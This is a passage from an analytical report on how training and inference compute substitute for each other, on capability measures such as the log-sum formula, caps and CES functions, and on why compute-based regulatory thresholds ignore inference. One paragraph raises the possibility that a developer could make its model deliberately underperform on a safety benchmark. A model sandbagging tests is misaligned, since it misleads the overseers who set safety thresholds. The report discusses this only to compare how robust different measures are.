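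Developers also have aims other than the highest score per task, such as fast answers and more customers, and they can't predict demand exactly. The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change the benefit of inference. In the simplified mathematical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), extra training can make each additional attempt more productive, and the best policy then puts more into training until that effect levels off. If a developer followed that policy, the calculation would underestimate the weight of inference.

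The implied weight also depends on what counts as training spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a company with that pattern spent as much on inference as on all its research and development compute, the implied weight would be 1 if all of that compute counts as training and 10 if only final training runs do.

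## Where training and inference stop substituting for each other

Under the log-sum measure, every equal-capability curve is an endless straight line on log-log axes, so enough inference compute can replace any amount of training compute. Measured curves are roughly straight for only one or two orders of magnitude before they bend.

### The limited span of the trade

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI drew equal-capability curves for the techniques whose exchange rates they had estimated. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical, a typical curve slopes in the middle, where a developer can trade one for the other. Further up, the curve becomes nearly vertical because more inference no longer saves any training. Towards the right, it tends to flatten because more training no longer saves much inference. Ruiloba Portilla saw rough outlines of the same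 pattern in public benchmark results and called the curves L-shaped.

Villalobos and Atkinson defined the span of a trade as the section where the exchange rate is better than six to one. For four of the five trades they measured, the span covered at most 1.6 orders of magnitude of either kind of compute. In Hex, the span also shrank as players improved, and at perfect play it disappeared, leaving a single combination of training and inference compute that used the least of both.

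Combining techniques can extend the span. In Hex, varying the network's size and the search tree together gave a span close to the sum of the spans from varying each alone. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is unusual, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. For instance, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more data both save inference compute by reducing the parameter count. They estimate that combinations can save 2 to 3 OOMs, and that new techniques of a similar kind would not raise the total above 3 or 4.

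The exception is the fifth trade, repeated sampling when answers are easy to check, where six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute might still be useful. But even here the gains may stop. When the mathematics model Minerva made repeated attempts at an easier set of problems, its accuracy levelled off, even though one correct attempt was enough for a problem to count as solved.

Ord's example of a 10²⁴ FLOP model with four extra OOMs of inference therefore goes beyond the span of any ordinary technique and most combinations. How much of the span is left also depends on how much inference a model uses by default. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected widely deployed models to be near the low-inference end, because developers with many users have a reason to keep each answer cheap. A model that reasons at length by default has already used part of its span, so two extra OOMs will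 probably help it less than they would help a model that gives short answers.

### Plateaus in public benchmark results

To see whether the limit is moving, Ruiloba Portilla regrouped the public results by half-year of release, again averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. In every period, scores rose with token use and then levelled off or fell. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score.

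Later models, though, score higher at the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peak at a larger token budget. The one clear exception is a test of reasoning over long documents. The rate at which scores improve with extra tokens before the peak shows no consistent trend from older to newer models.

These plateaus are weaker evidence than they look, because each point on the charts is a different run and often a different model. If inefficient models tend to use the most tokens, the average score falls at high token counts even if no single model gets worse with more inference. Scores on some benchmarks also flatten because models already answer nearly every question correctly. McFadyen and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing the same models at every budget, and they found a near-zero gain on HealthBench.

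Ruiloba Portilla concludes that, if the pattern holds, there is a limit to how much capability inference can add at any given amount of training compute. This somewhat weakens Ord's worry that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, but Ruiloba Portilla still thinks that training-compute thresholds should allow for a jump in capability from inference.

### Producing a right answer and choosing it

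One cause of plateaus is that a system can produce a right answer without recognizing it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a model gets the easy task right in 80% of attempts and the hard one in 20%. If it makes k attempts and a perfect verifier picks out any right answer, its average success rate is

1 − ½(0.2)ᵏ − ½(0.8)ᵏ

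Both powers shrink towards zero as k grows, so the success rate approaches 100%. Majority voting gives a very different result:

| Attempts | Perfect verifier, average | Voting, easy task | Voting, hard task | Voting, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 6% | 50% |
| 11 | 96% | 99% | 1% | 50% |

More votes make the majority answer more consistent, whether it is right or wrong. With these two success rates, the gain on the easy task cancels the loss on the hard one, so the average is 50% for any number of attempts. With success rates of 90% and 40%, the average would be 65% for one attempt and 66% for three, but increasing the inference budget further would lower it towards 50%.

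Voting benefits from the many possible wrong answers that real questions usually have, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model found the right answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting chose it for only 45%, a level it reached after about 64 attempts. For more than half of the problems that voting got right, most of the individual attempts were wrong.

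Bay and Yearick show that the limit for voting accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Going from 64 to 256 attempts adds 0.6 OOMs of inference compute, which raises the log-sum score by 0.42 at a relative weight of 0.7, but it barely improved voting accuracy. The gap between how often the attempts include a right answer and how often voting chooses it was smaller for stronger models on easier problems. On school mathematics, 10,000 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model included a right answer to essentially every problem, and voting chose it for 87% of them. With the 70-billion-parameter version, voting chose the right answer for 97%. All these models are small or old by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer ones.

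A learned verifier, which scores each answer, usually does better than voting and worse than a perfect verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the accuracy of both voting and selection by a learned verifier levelled off well below the share of problems the model had solved at least once. The reason, according to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), is that a verifier's errors limit the gain from repeated sampling.

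A short calculation shows how strict this limit can be. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that the verifier accepts. If the model is right in 20% of attempts, the returned answer is right with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts can't raise the result above 71%. If the model is right in only 1% of attempts, the result is 9%. An imperfect verifier is therefore least useful on hard tasks, where a model most needs many attempts.

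### Skills the model never learned

Even a perfect verifier can select a correct answer only if the AI system generates at least one. In the skill-search model, a system that lacks a skill the task requires cannot do so, no matter how many steps it takes.

In their model of repeated sampling, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues divide tasks into a share A that the AI can solve at least occasionally and a remainder that it can never solve. With a perfect verifier, the success rate approaches A as attempts increase. If A is 0.85, more sampling cannot raise the success rate above 85%. Raising A requires more training, a different way of running the AI, or outside help.

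In practice it is hard to tell a zero chance of success from a very small one. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described a test on ten randomly chosen problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each problem and solved none. But if its chance had been one in 1,000 on every problem, it would still have failed all 1,000 attempts 37% of the time. The test suggests that slightly more sampling is unlikely to bring large gains, but it can't show that GPT-5 would never have solved these problems.

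An outside source can sometimes make up for knowledge a model lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in the benchmark's hardest tier that no model had solved before. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Without that preprint, more attempts might not have succeeded.

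The flat part of the L-shaped curve has a related cause. In the skill-search model, a task that requires 100 skills in sequence takes at least 100 steps, even if every step succeeds. More training reduces the number of failed steps, but once few remain, it can't reduce inference much further unless the model also learns to solve the task in fewer, larger steps.

### When training changes the value of inference

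The log-sum measure also assumes that an extra OOM of inference is worth the same to every model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 2, that complicates this assumption. They let the success rate per step, r, rise with the model's number of parameters, N, and ask how much the chance of completing a skill in t steps, 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ, improves when N increases slightly. The answer is

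t(1 − r)ᵗ⁻¹ × dr/dN

where dr/dN is the improvement in r per added parameter. For small r, this grows with t as long as t is below 1/r − 1. Longer reasoning then makes the benefit of a larger model steeper. At r = 0.01 the benefit is greatest at about 99 steps, where it is 37 times as large as with a single step.

Suppose a larger model doubles r from 1% to 2%. With one step, the chance of success rises by one percentage point. With 50 steps, it rises from 39.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 24 points. With 500 steps, both models almost always succeed, and the gain is less than one point.

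A plain sum can't represent this pattern if it is read as the success rate, because an OOM of training would add the same number of percentage points at every inference budget. An S-shaped function of the sum can, because doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate about as much as doubling r. With 100 steps, the smaller model in the example succeeds 63.4% of the time. The theorem therefore counts against treating C_OOM as a benchmark score, but not necessarily against using it to rank systems.

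Rankings go wrong when the exchange rate changes. Suppose one OOM of training teaches a model a new skill and raises r from 0.01% to 1%, while the next OOM only raises it to 2%. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the first OOM of training replaces two OOMs of inference and the second replaces only 0.3. The relative weight of inference is then 0.5 for the first and 3.3 for the second, so no single weight describes both.

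There is some evidence of such an interaction in practice. For DeepMind's AlphaCode, Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a formula in which the logarithm of training compute multiplies the effect of sampling instead of adding to it:

accuracy = (A + a log C_tr) × S(log C_inf)

Here A and a are fitted constants and S is an S-shaped curve. When only ten answers could be submitted, S levelled off, so a model with more training gained more from each order of magnitude of inference compute and reached a higher plateau. No amount of sampling would then bring the weaker model up to the stronger one's plateau. This result is tentative because the data covered few orders of magnitude.

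Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and found that on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On a test of agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. Part of such a difference can come from measuring the gain per token instead of per OOM, because if two models gain equally from each tenfold increase in tokens, the one that starts with fewer tokens gains more per token. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that how training compute affects either the slope or the plateau remains unclear.

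### A cap on counted inference

The simplest repair is to stop counting inference beyond a fixed number of OOMs. With a relative weight of 0.7 and a cap of two OOMs above the reference budget, the formula is

score = log(C_tr) + 0.7 × min(log(C_inf / C_ref), 2)

The function "min" takes the smaller of the two values, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can score at most 24 + 1.4 = 25.4, equivalent to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Without the cap, Ord's four orders of magnitude of inference would give 26.8, equivalent to about 25 times as much training compute as the capped score.

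Epoch AI uses a formula of this kind in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy:

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m), with ι no larger than ι_max

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, ι is the inference multiplier, and m is the number of OOMs of inference that replace one OOM of training. Taking logarithms turns this into the log-sum measure with a relative weight of 1/m and a cap of log(ι_max). Epoch AI puts m at roughly 1 to 2, so the weight is between 0.5 and 1. In its example, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with up to 100 times the inference and m = 2 gives

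10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹ FLOP

Epoch AI adds the cap because, beyond these bounds, extra inference can't replace a larger training run.

A cap adds only one number to the measure, and a tester can check it by running a model at 100 and then 1,000 times the reference budget. If the score still rises, the cap is too low for that model and task. However, a single cap applies the same limit to majority voting, which may stop helping after a few dozen attempts, and to automatic proof checking, which may remain useful for several orders of magnitude. It also makes the value of inference drop from 0.7 to zero at a single point, whereas real curves bend gradually.

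### S-curves and constant elasticity

For Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson used a sum of two S-curves:

performance = E + S₁(log C_tr) + S₂(log M)

Performance is an Elo rating, E is a constant, and M is the number of positions in the search tree, which is proportional to inference compute per move. Each curve starts flat, rises in a nearly straight line, and flattens again. When both inputs are in the straight parts, the formula is the log-sum measure plus a constant. Outside them, the inputs stop substituting for each other in this way. The highest possible rating requires both curves to be at their tops, so neither input can make up for a shortfall in the other. This matches the single point that Villalobos and Atkinson found at perfect play.

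Using these curves requires estimating more numbers, because each curve needs at least a starting point, an end point and a slope. Those numbers also depend on how developers divide training compute between model size and data. The result describes performance at one task, so a plateau in Hex is weak evidence of where a language model will stop improving at mathematics.

The third option comes from economics. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function combines two inputs with an extra parameter, ρ, for how easily one can replace the other:

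Q = [αTᵖ + (1 − α)Iᵖ]^(1/p), with p = ρ

T and I are training and inference compute divided by reference amounts, and α sets their relative importance. At ρ = 1, the function is a weighted sum of raw FLOP. As ρ approaches zero, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas product behind the log-sum measure. When ρ is negative, each input has diminishing power to replace the other. The equal-capability curves bend toward an L shape as ρ falls, and in the limit of negative infinity only the scarcer input affects capability.

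The relative weight is no longer fixed, but equals

b/a = ((1 − α)/α) × (I/T)^ρ

For example, if ρ = −0.3 and α is chosen so that the weight is 0.7 for a 10²⁴ FLOP model at the reference budget, each extra OOM of inference halves the weight and each extra OOM of training doubles it. The direction matches Hex, where inference had a higher weight among the strongest players.

The table compares three of the formulas for the 10²⁴ FLOP model. The CES column gives the logarithm of the training compute that would produce the same Q at the reference budget.

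| Extra inference (OOMs) | Log-sum | Capped at 2 OOMs | CES, ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 25.4 | 25.7 |

The cap and the CES function give similar answers for this model at large budgets, but they differ more for other models. In the CES example, one extra OOM of inference is worth 0.6 OOMs of training to the 10²⁴ FLOP model but 1.7 OOMs to a 10²⁵ FLOP model, because inference is the scarcer input for the larger model. These figures depend heavily on ρ and the reference amounts, and no published experiment gives reliable values for them for current language models.

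A single CES function probably doesn't cover every technique, either. Villalobos and Atkinson think it suits trades whose span stays constant as models grow, such as changing the ratio of model size to data. They suggest a logarithmic version for tree search and for code generation with few submissions, where the span shrinks near perfect performance, and a different type of curve for code generation with unlimited attempts. An earlier Epoch AI report concluded that a CES function might not describe the trade well enough. Until researchers have better data, a cap is the more practical fix because it is easier to explain and correct.

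### New methods keep raising the plateaus

Any cap based on past experiments may soon be too low. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, and AISI observed no plateau. On AISI's separate suite of narrower security tasks, the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens. These results are good evidence against a low cap for security work, although the gains may level off at budgets larger than those tested.

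Better selection among candidate answers can also raise a plateau without any change in training compute. *FineVerify* (2026) tested a method that breaks a search question into smaller questions and checks each candidate answer against evidence for each of them. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16 and was still rising. With methods that gave each candidate a single score, accuracy flattened or improved only slowly. Sixteen attempts use only 1.2 OOMs more inference compute than one, or somewhat more with the checking included. The experiment therefore shows a better use of inference within the usual span but doesn't show that the span can be extended.

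Results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath show how quickly an observed ceiling can become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, all the models tested through GPT-5.2 Pro had together solved 17 of the 48 problems, or 35%. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on its own. Because GPT-5.4 Pro is a new model, its higher score is consistent with the view that each model has a limit. Outsiders don't know how much of the gain came from extra training, better algorithms or longer reasoning.

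The reply is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent cap than to any cap at all. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, useful budgets have grown, but scores still level off. A regulator could revise the cap as testers find gains at larger budgets. For example, raising it from two orders of magnitude to three would increase the highest possible score of the 10²⁴ FLOP model from 25.4 to 26.1.

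## Different tasks and dates need different weights

A cap limits how much inference counts, but below the cap the formula gives every OOM of inference the same value on every task. In practice, an OOM can help a lot on one task and hardly at all on another.

### Where inference helps most and least

Extra inference helps most when answers are easy to check, so that a system can discard its failed attempts, or when the work splits into steps, so that each piece of reasoning can build on the last. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives two signs that a task will benefit: people solve it by slow, methodical reasoning, and it takes them a long time, as with proving a theorem. Recalling a stranger's birthday has neither sign. Epoch AI's 2023 exchange rates accordingly exclude language tasks that need specific factual knowledge or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

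Later experiments support this exception. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to search. Most models did not become consistently more accurate when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort (0.9 OOMs more), but its accuracy hardly changed. For a task like this, b is close to zero, so the relative weight is too.

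Longer reasoning also made some models more likely to guess. At higher effort, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on one test were to questions it had previously declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain the lack of improvement. An arbitrary fact is one that nobody could work out from the question, so a model can only get it from its parameters, and further processing can't add information that the parameters lack.

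But a model may hold a fact and fail to retrieve it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning improved recall even on simple factual questions. With reasoning on, one model nearly doubled the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in many attempts. Part of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning, because recalling related facts helps a model reach the right one, but extra computation also helps by itself. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one test was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Repeating the phrase beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

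The two findings are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compare some reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compare long reasoning with short. For factual recall, the first stretch of reasoning helps but later OOMs of inference compute add little, so its weight depends on the reference budget as well as the task.

The value of inference also varies among tasks that clearly benefit from reasoning. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. This difference is 0.6 OOMs of training compute, though some of it may come from reasoning training rather than longer thinking. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps more when answers are easy to check, partly because such answers give developers a clear signal to train on. It also warns that nobody can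 reliably predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

### Two gpt-oss models on the same benchmarks

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and users can run both at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model, which had nine times the training compute, was ahead at every token budget. But which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, the customer service test.

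Ruiloba Portilla describes the 5.15 as a ratio of gains per extra token, but the calculation in the appendix divides the change in score between the low and high settings by the change in the logarithm of tokens. It is therefore a ratio of gains per OOM, which is what b measures, and the difference can't arise just because one model starts with fewer tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla attributes this to task difficulty. The larger model tended to gain more on benchmarks that Epoch AI's difficulty index rates as hard, and the smaller model tended to gain more on easier ones, although the correspondence isn't exact. The smaller model may be able to solve some problems but not others, however long it reasons. Task length may also matter, since larger models tend to do better on long tasks.

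This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two models, both from one developer. Each slope comes from only two scores, so a small error in a score could change the ratio a lot. For example, if the smaller model gained 2 points per OOM and the larger one 10.3, the ratio would be 5.15. A true gain of 1 or 3 points for the smaller model would make it 10.3 or 3.4.

A difference in slope also doesn't prove a difference in relative weight. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a model that solves 27% of problems gains about five times as much from a small increase in C_OOM as a model that solves 4%. This applies to extra training as well as extra inference, so the relative weight b/a stays the same. The gpt-oss results are good evidence that one number can't predict how many percentage points extra inference adds, but weaker evidence about the relative weight of training and inference.

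### How the weight can reverse a ranking

Where the exchange rate does vary, it can change which system comes first. Suppose system A has 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP of inference per task, while system B has 10²⁵ and 10¹⁷. With A's inference as the reference budget, their scores are:

| Relative weight (b/a) | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 25.0 | A |
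| 0.4 | 26.0 | 25.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 26.0 | 26.4 | B |

A leads by one OOM of training and B by two OOMs of inference, so they tie when each OOM of inference is worth half an OOM of training. In general, the tie comes at

b/a = (A's lead in OOMs of training) / (B's lead in OOMs of inference)

Published estimates of the weight rank the two models differently. Ord's 0.7 puts B first, whereas the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 from Claude's longer thinking puts A first or level with B. Both rankings can be right for different tasks, since B may be better at mathematics and A at recalling facts.

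Some comparisons depend less on the weight. If B used four OOMs more inference than A, the tie would move to a weight of 0.25, and B would lead at every weight in Ord's range, provided its performance had not plateaued. Testers can report the weight at which two systems tie to show how much the ranking depends on the choice of weight.

### The benchmark behind an effective-compute figure

The estimated weight depends on the test chosen to measure capability. Any effective-compute figure also depends on the test, as Larsen argues with the example of a chain of thought, which raises task scores without improving perplexity.

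If a researcher fitted the log-sum measure to perplexity, longer chains of thought would get zero weight and the formula would reduce to training compute alone. Fitting it to a mathematics exam would give inference a positive weight. Each result would describe the model correctly, but only on the test used to fit it.

Larsen found that AI companies had overlooked this problem in their safety policies. In its policy, Anthropic measured effective compute by tracking capabilities such as loss on a test set, but didn't explain how to treat techniques that improve task performance without changing the loss. OpenAI's policy called for new safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, without defining the term.

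Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly. A developer might, for example, run thorough safety tests after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark such as GPQA. One objection is that a developer could deliberately make its model do badly on that benchmark. Larsen replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because it also comes from benchmark results. The log-sum measure is somewhat better protected because its inputs are raw FLOP, so once the weights are fixed, a developer can't lower the result by making the model underperform on a test.

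Even the pace of AI progress can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but found no acceleration on a fourth, based on results from WeirdML V2. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed an acceleration.

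### Composite indices and single dangerous skills

One way to reduce the dependence on any single test is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by applying the exam-question formula from the section on estimating the weight to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are now the difficulty and discrimination of a whole benchmark. A statistical fit finds the values that best match the known scores. Epoch AI sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

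An index of this kind is a better test of the log-sum measure than a single percentage score, because it doesn't flatten as models approach 100% on one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, also doesn't assume any particular relationship between training compute and performance, so a researcher could fit a and b to the index without circular reasoning.

The resulting weight would still depend on the mix of tests. For example, a hypothetical index combines a mathematics test and a factual recall test. An OOM of training compute adds 10 points on both tests, while an OOM of inference compute adds 8 points in mathematics and none in factual recall. If the two tests count equally, b is 4 and b/a is 0.4, so system A in the earlier table ranks first. If mathematics counts for three quarters of the index, b/a is 0.6 and system B ranks first.

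Real indices often change their mix of tests. On September 4, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Within days, the company moved to version 4.3, which replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the index. The two models tied at 53 on the new version.

Index scores also depend on the chosen inference budget. Artificial Analysis allows each reasoning model the maximum output its developer permits, so budgets differ between models. Estimating b requires index scores for the same model at several budgets, which Artificial Analysis has published for some models, including GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels.

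An average can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill, which is the larger problem for safety. If an index gives equal weight to 20 tests and only one covers cyberattacks, a rise from 10% to 90% on that test adds four points to the average. A four-point improvement on every test would add the same amount.

Leading models have uneven strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. This fits an older pattern that Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found across most generations of Claude.

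A general index can leave out most of a field such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an early version of that index (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The current Intelligence Index has no separate category for cybersecurity or biological weapons, although some of its terminal tasks may draw on related skills.

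Even a cybersecurity index combines different skills. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known software weaknesses, but found it unclear how much better it was at discovering them. Companies with access to the model reported a far larger number of serious weaknesses than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may reflect more inference compute rather than a more capable model. Neither a general index nor a count of discoveries separates these two causes, so a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would need weights fitted to attack tasks at several known inference budgets.

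### How better algorithms make weights go out of date

Weights can also become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods make each FLOP of training g_tr times as effective and each FLOP of inference g_inf times as effective. Performance then depends on

a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf) + [a log(g_tr) + b log(g_inf)]

The part in brackets is the effect of better algorithms. If g_tr and g_inf are the same at every scale, a and b don't change. But a new system needs a lower C_OOM to match an old one, so C_OOM values from different years are not comparable.

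Recent estimates of g_tr are well above the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found in older language models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* derived its figure from Intelligence Index scores. Some of these gains may come from longer reasoning, because models with the same benchmark score can use different amounts of inference compute.

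For inference, most of the data is about prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used data from April 2024 to late 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the most cost-effective models. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year.

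| What it takes to reach a given performance | Annual reduction | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1.0 |
| Training compute, MIRI | 60 times | 1.8 |
| Price of inference, Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Inference after price adjustments, Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 0.5 |
| Cost of running the Intelligence Index, Ruiloba Portilla | 73 times (median) | 1.9 |

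If the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year and the inference compute falls threefold, the score needed falls by 1 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 1.3 a year, using a relative weight of 0.7 for inference. A system that scores 25 would then match one from a year earlier that scored 26.3. The yearly drop is a rough figure because the two estimates may count some improvements twice. For instance, a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one saves both training and inference compute.

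A more efficient system can have a lower log-sum than its predecessor. In tests of coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored seven points higher. If both models had the same training compute and FLOP per token, the log-sum at a relative weight of 0.7 would be 0.33 lower for Astra than for Sol.

The weights change when an improvement helps more at larger scales. In the comparison of LSTMs and transformers described earlier, Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain grew by 0.6 OOMs over those 1.5 OOMs of training compute, so each OOM of transformer training was worth about 1.4 OOMs of LSTM training. If a changed that much while b stayed the same, a relative weight of 0.7 would fall to about 0.5, and system B's lead over system A would shrink to a near tie.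 Because the models compared were so small, this calculation shows only how such a change could happen.

Changes in inference could instead raise b. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. If the compute needed fell in the same pattern, moving from a low score to a high one would take fewer extra OOMs of inference than before. But these prices come from different models, and the researchers suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may explain the faster fall at the top. Either could make each token cheaper without making longer reasoning more useful.

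Whether b/a is rising or falling is therefore unknown. Ruiloba Portilla found that the gain from extra tokens fell steadily on AIME but fluctuated on other tests, and had too few results to tell whether the exchange rate between training and inference was changing. Finding out would require repeating the measurement on later models within the same bands of training compute. GPQA Diamond, the test used for Ruiloba Portilla's main estimate, is becoming less useful for this. Artificial Analysis dropped it from the Intelligence Index in September 2026 because the best models had reached the top of its useful range.

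## Using the measure in rules and thresholds

Researchers can report a range of weights, but legislators who write the measure into law have to choose one for every model the law covers. No legislature has tried this with inference compute. The thresholds that governments have adopted or proposed count the compute used to make a model but not the compute later used to run it.

### What existing thresholds count

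| Rule | Status | Threshold | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ operations | Training; unclear for fine-tuning |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and a cost of $100 million | Training, with a separate limit for fine-tuning |
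| California SB 53 | Enacted | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Proposed, since revised | 10²⁶ operations | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications |

None of these rules counts inference after release. The AI Act is the most explicit about this limit. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, counts compute for activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". This includes inference used to generate synthetic data before release, but not a customer's long reasoning run afterwards. The provider of a model above the Act's threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

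Inference compute does matter once a model is covered. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which details the Act's rules for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for it. A developer may therefore have to consider long reasoning when assessing a model's risks, even though long reasoning can't bring the model above the threshold.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order left the treatment of fine-tuning unclear and did not consider inference. The order also had a separate threshold for computing clusters, which Erben and colleagues give as a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is the peak speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. Because this threshold measured hardware,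 it could cover a data centre that only ran models, but it measured total computing capacity rather than the compute used on one task.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 combines the 10²⁶ threshold with a revenue test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. The three states' definitions of a frontier model are probably similar, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal law largely matches all of them.

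Bills in Congress have followed the same pattern. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used the same number and set stricter duties for companies that spend heavily on AI development. Its definition of that spending covers training, modification, security and evaluation, but doesn't mention the cost of serving customers.

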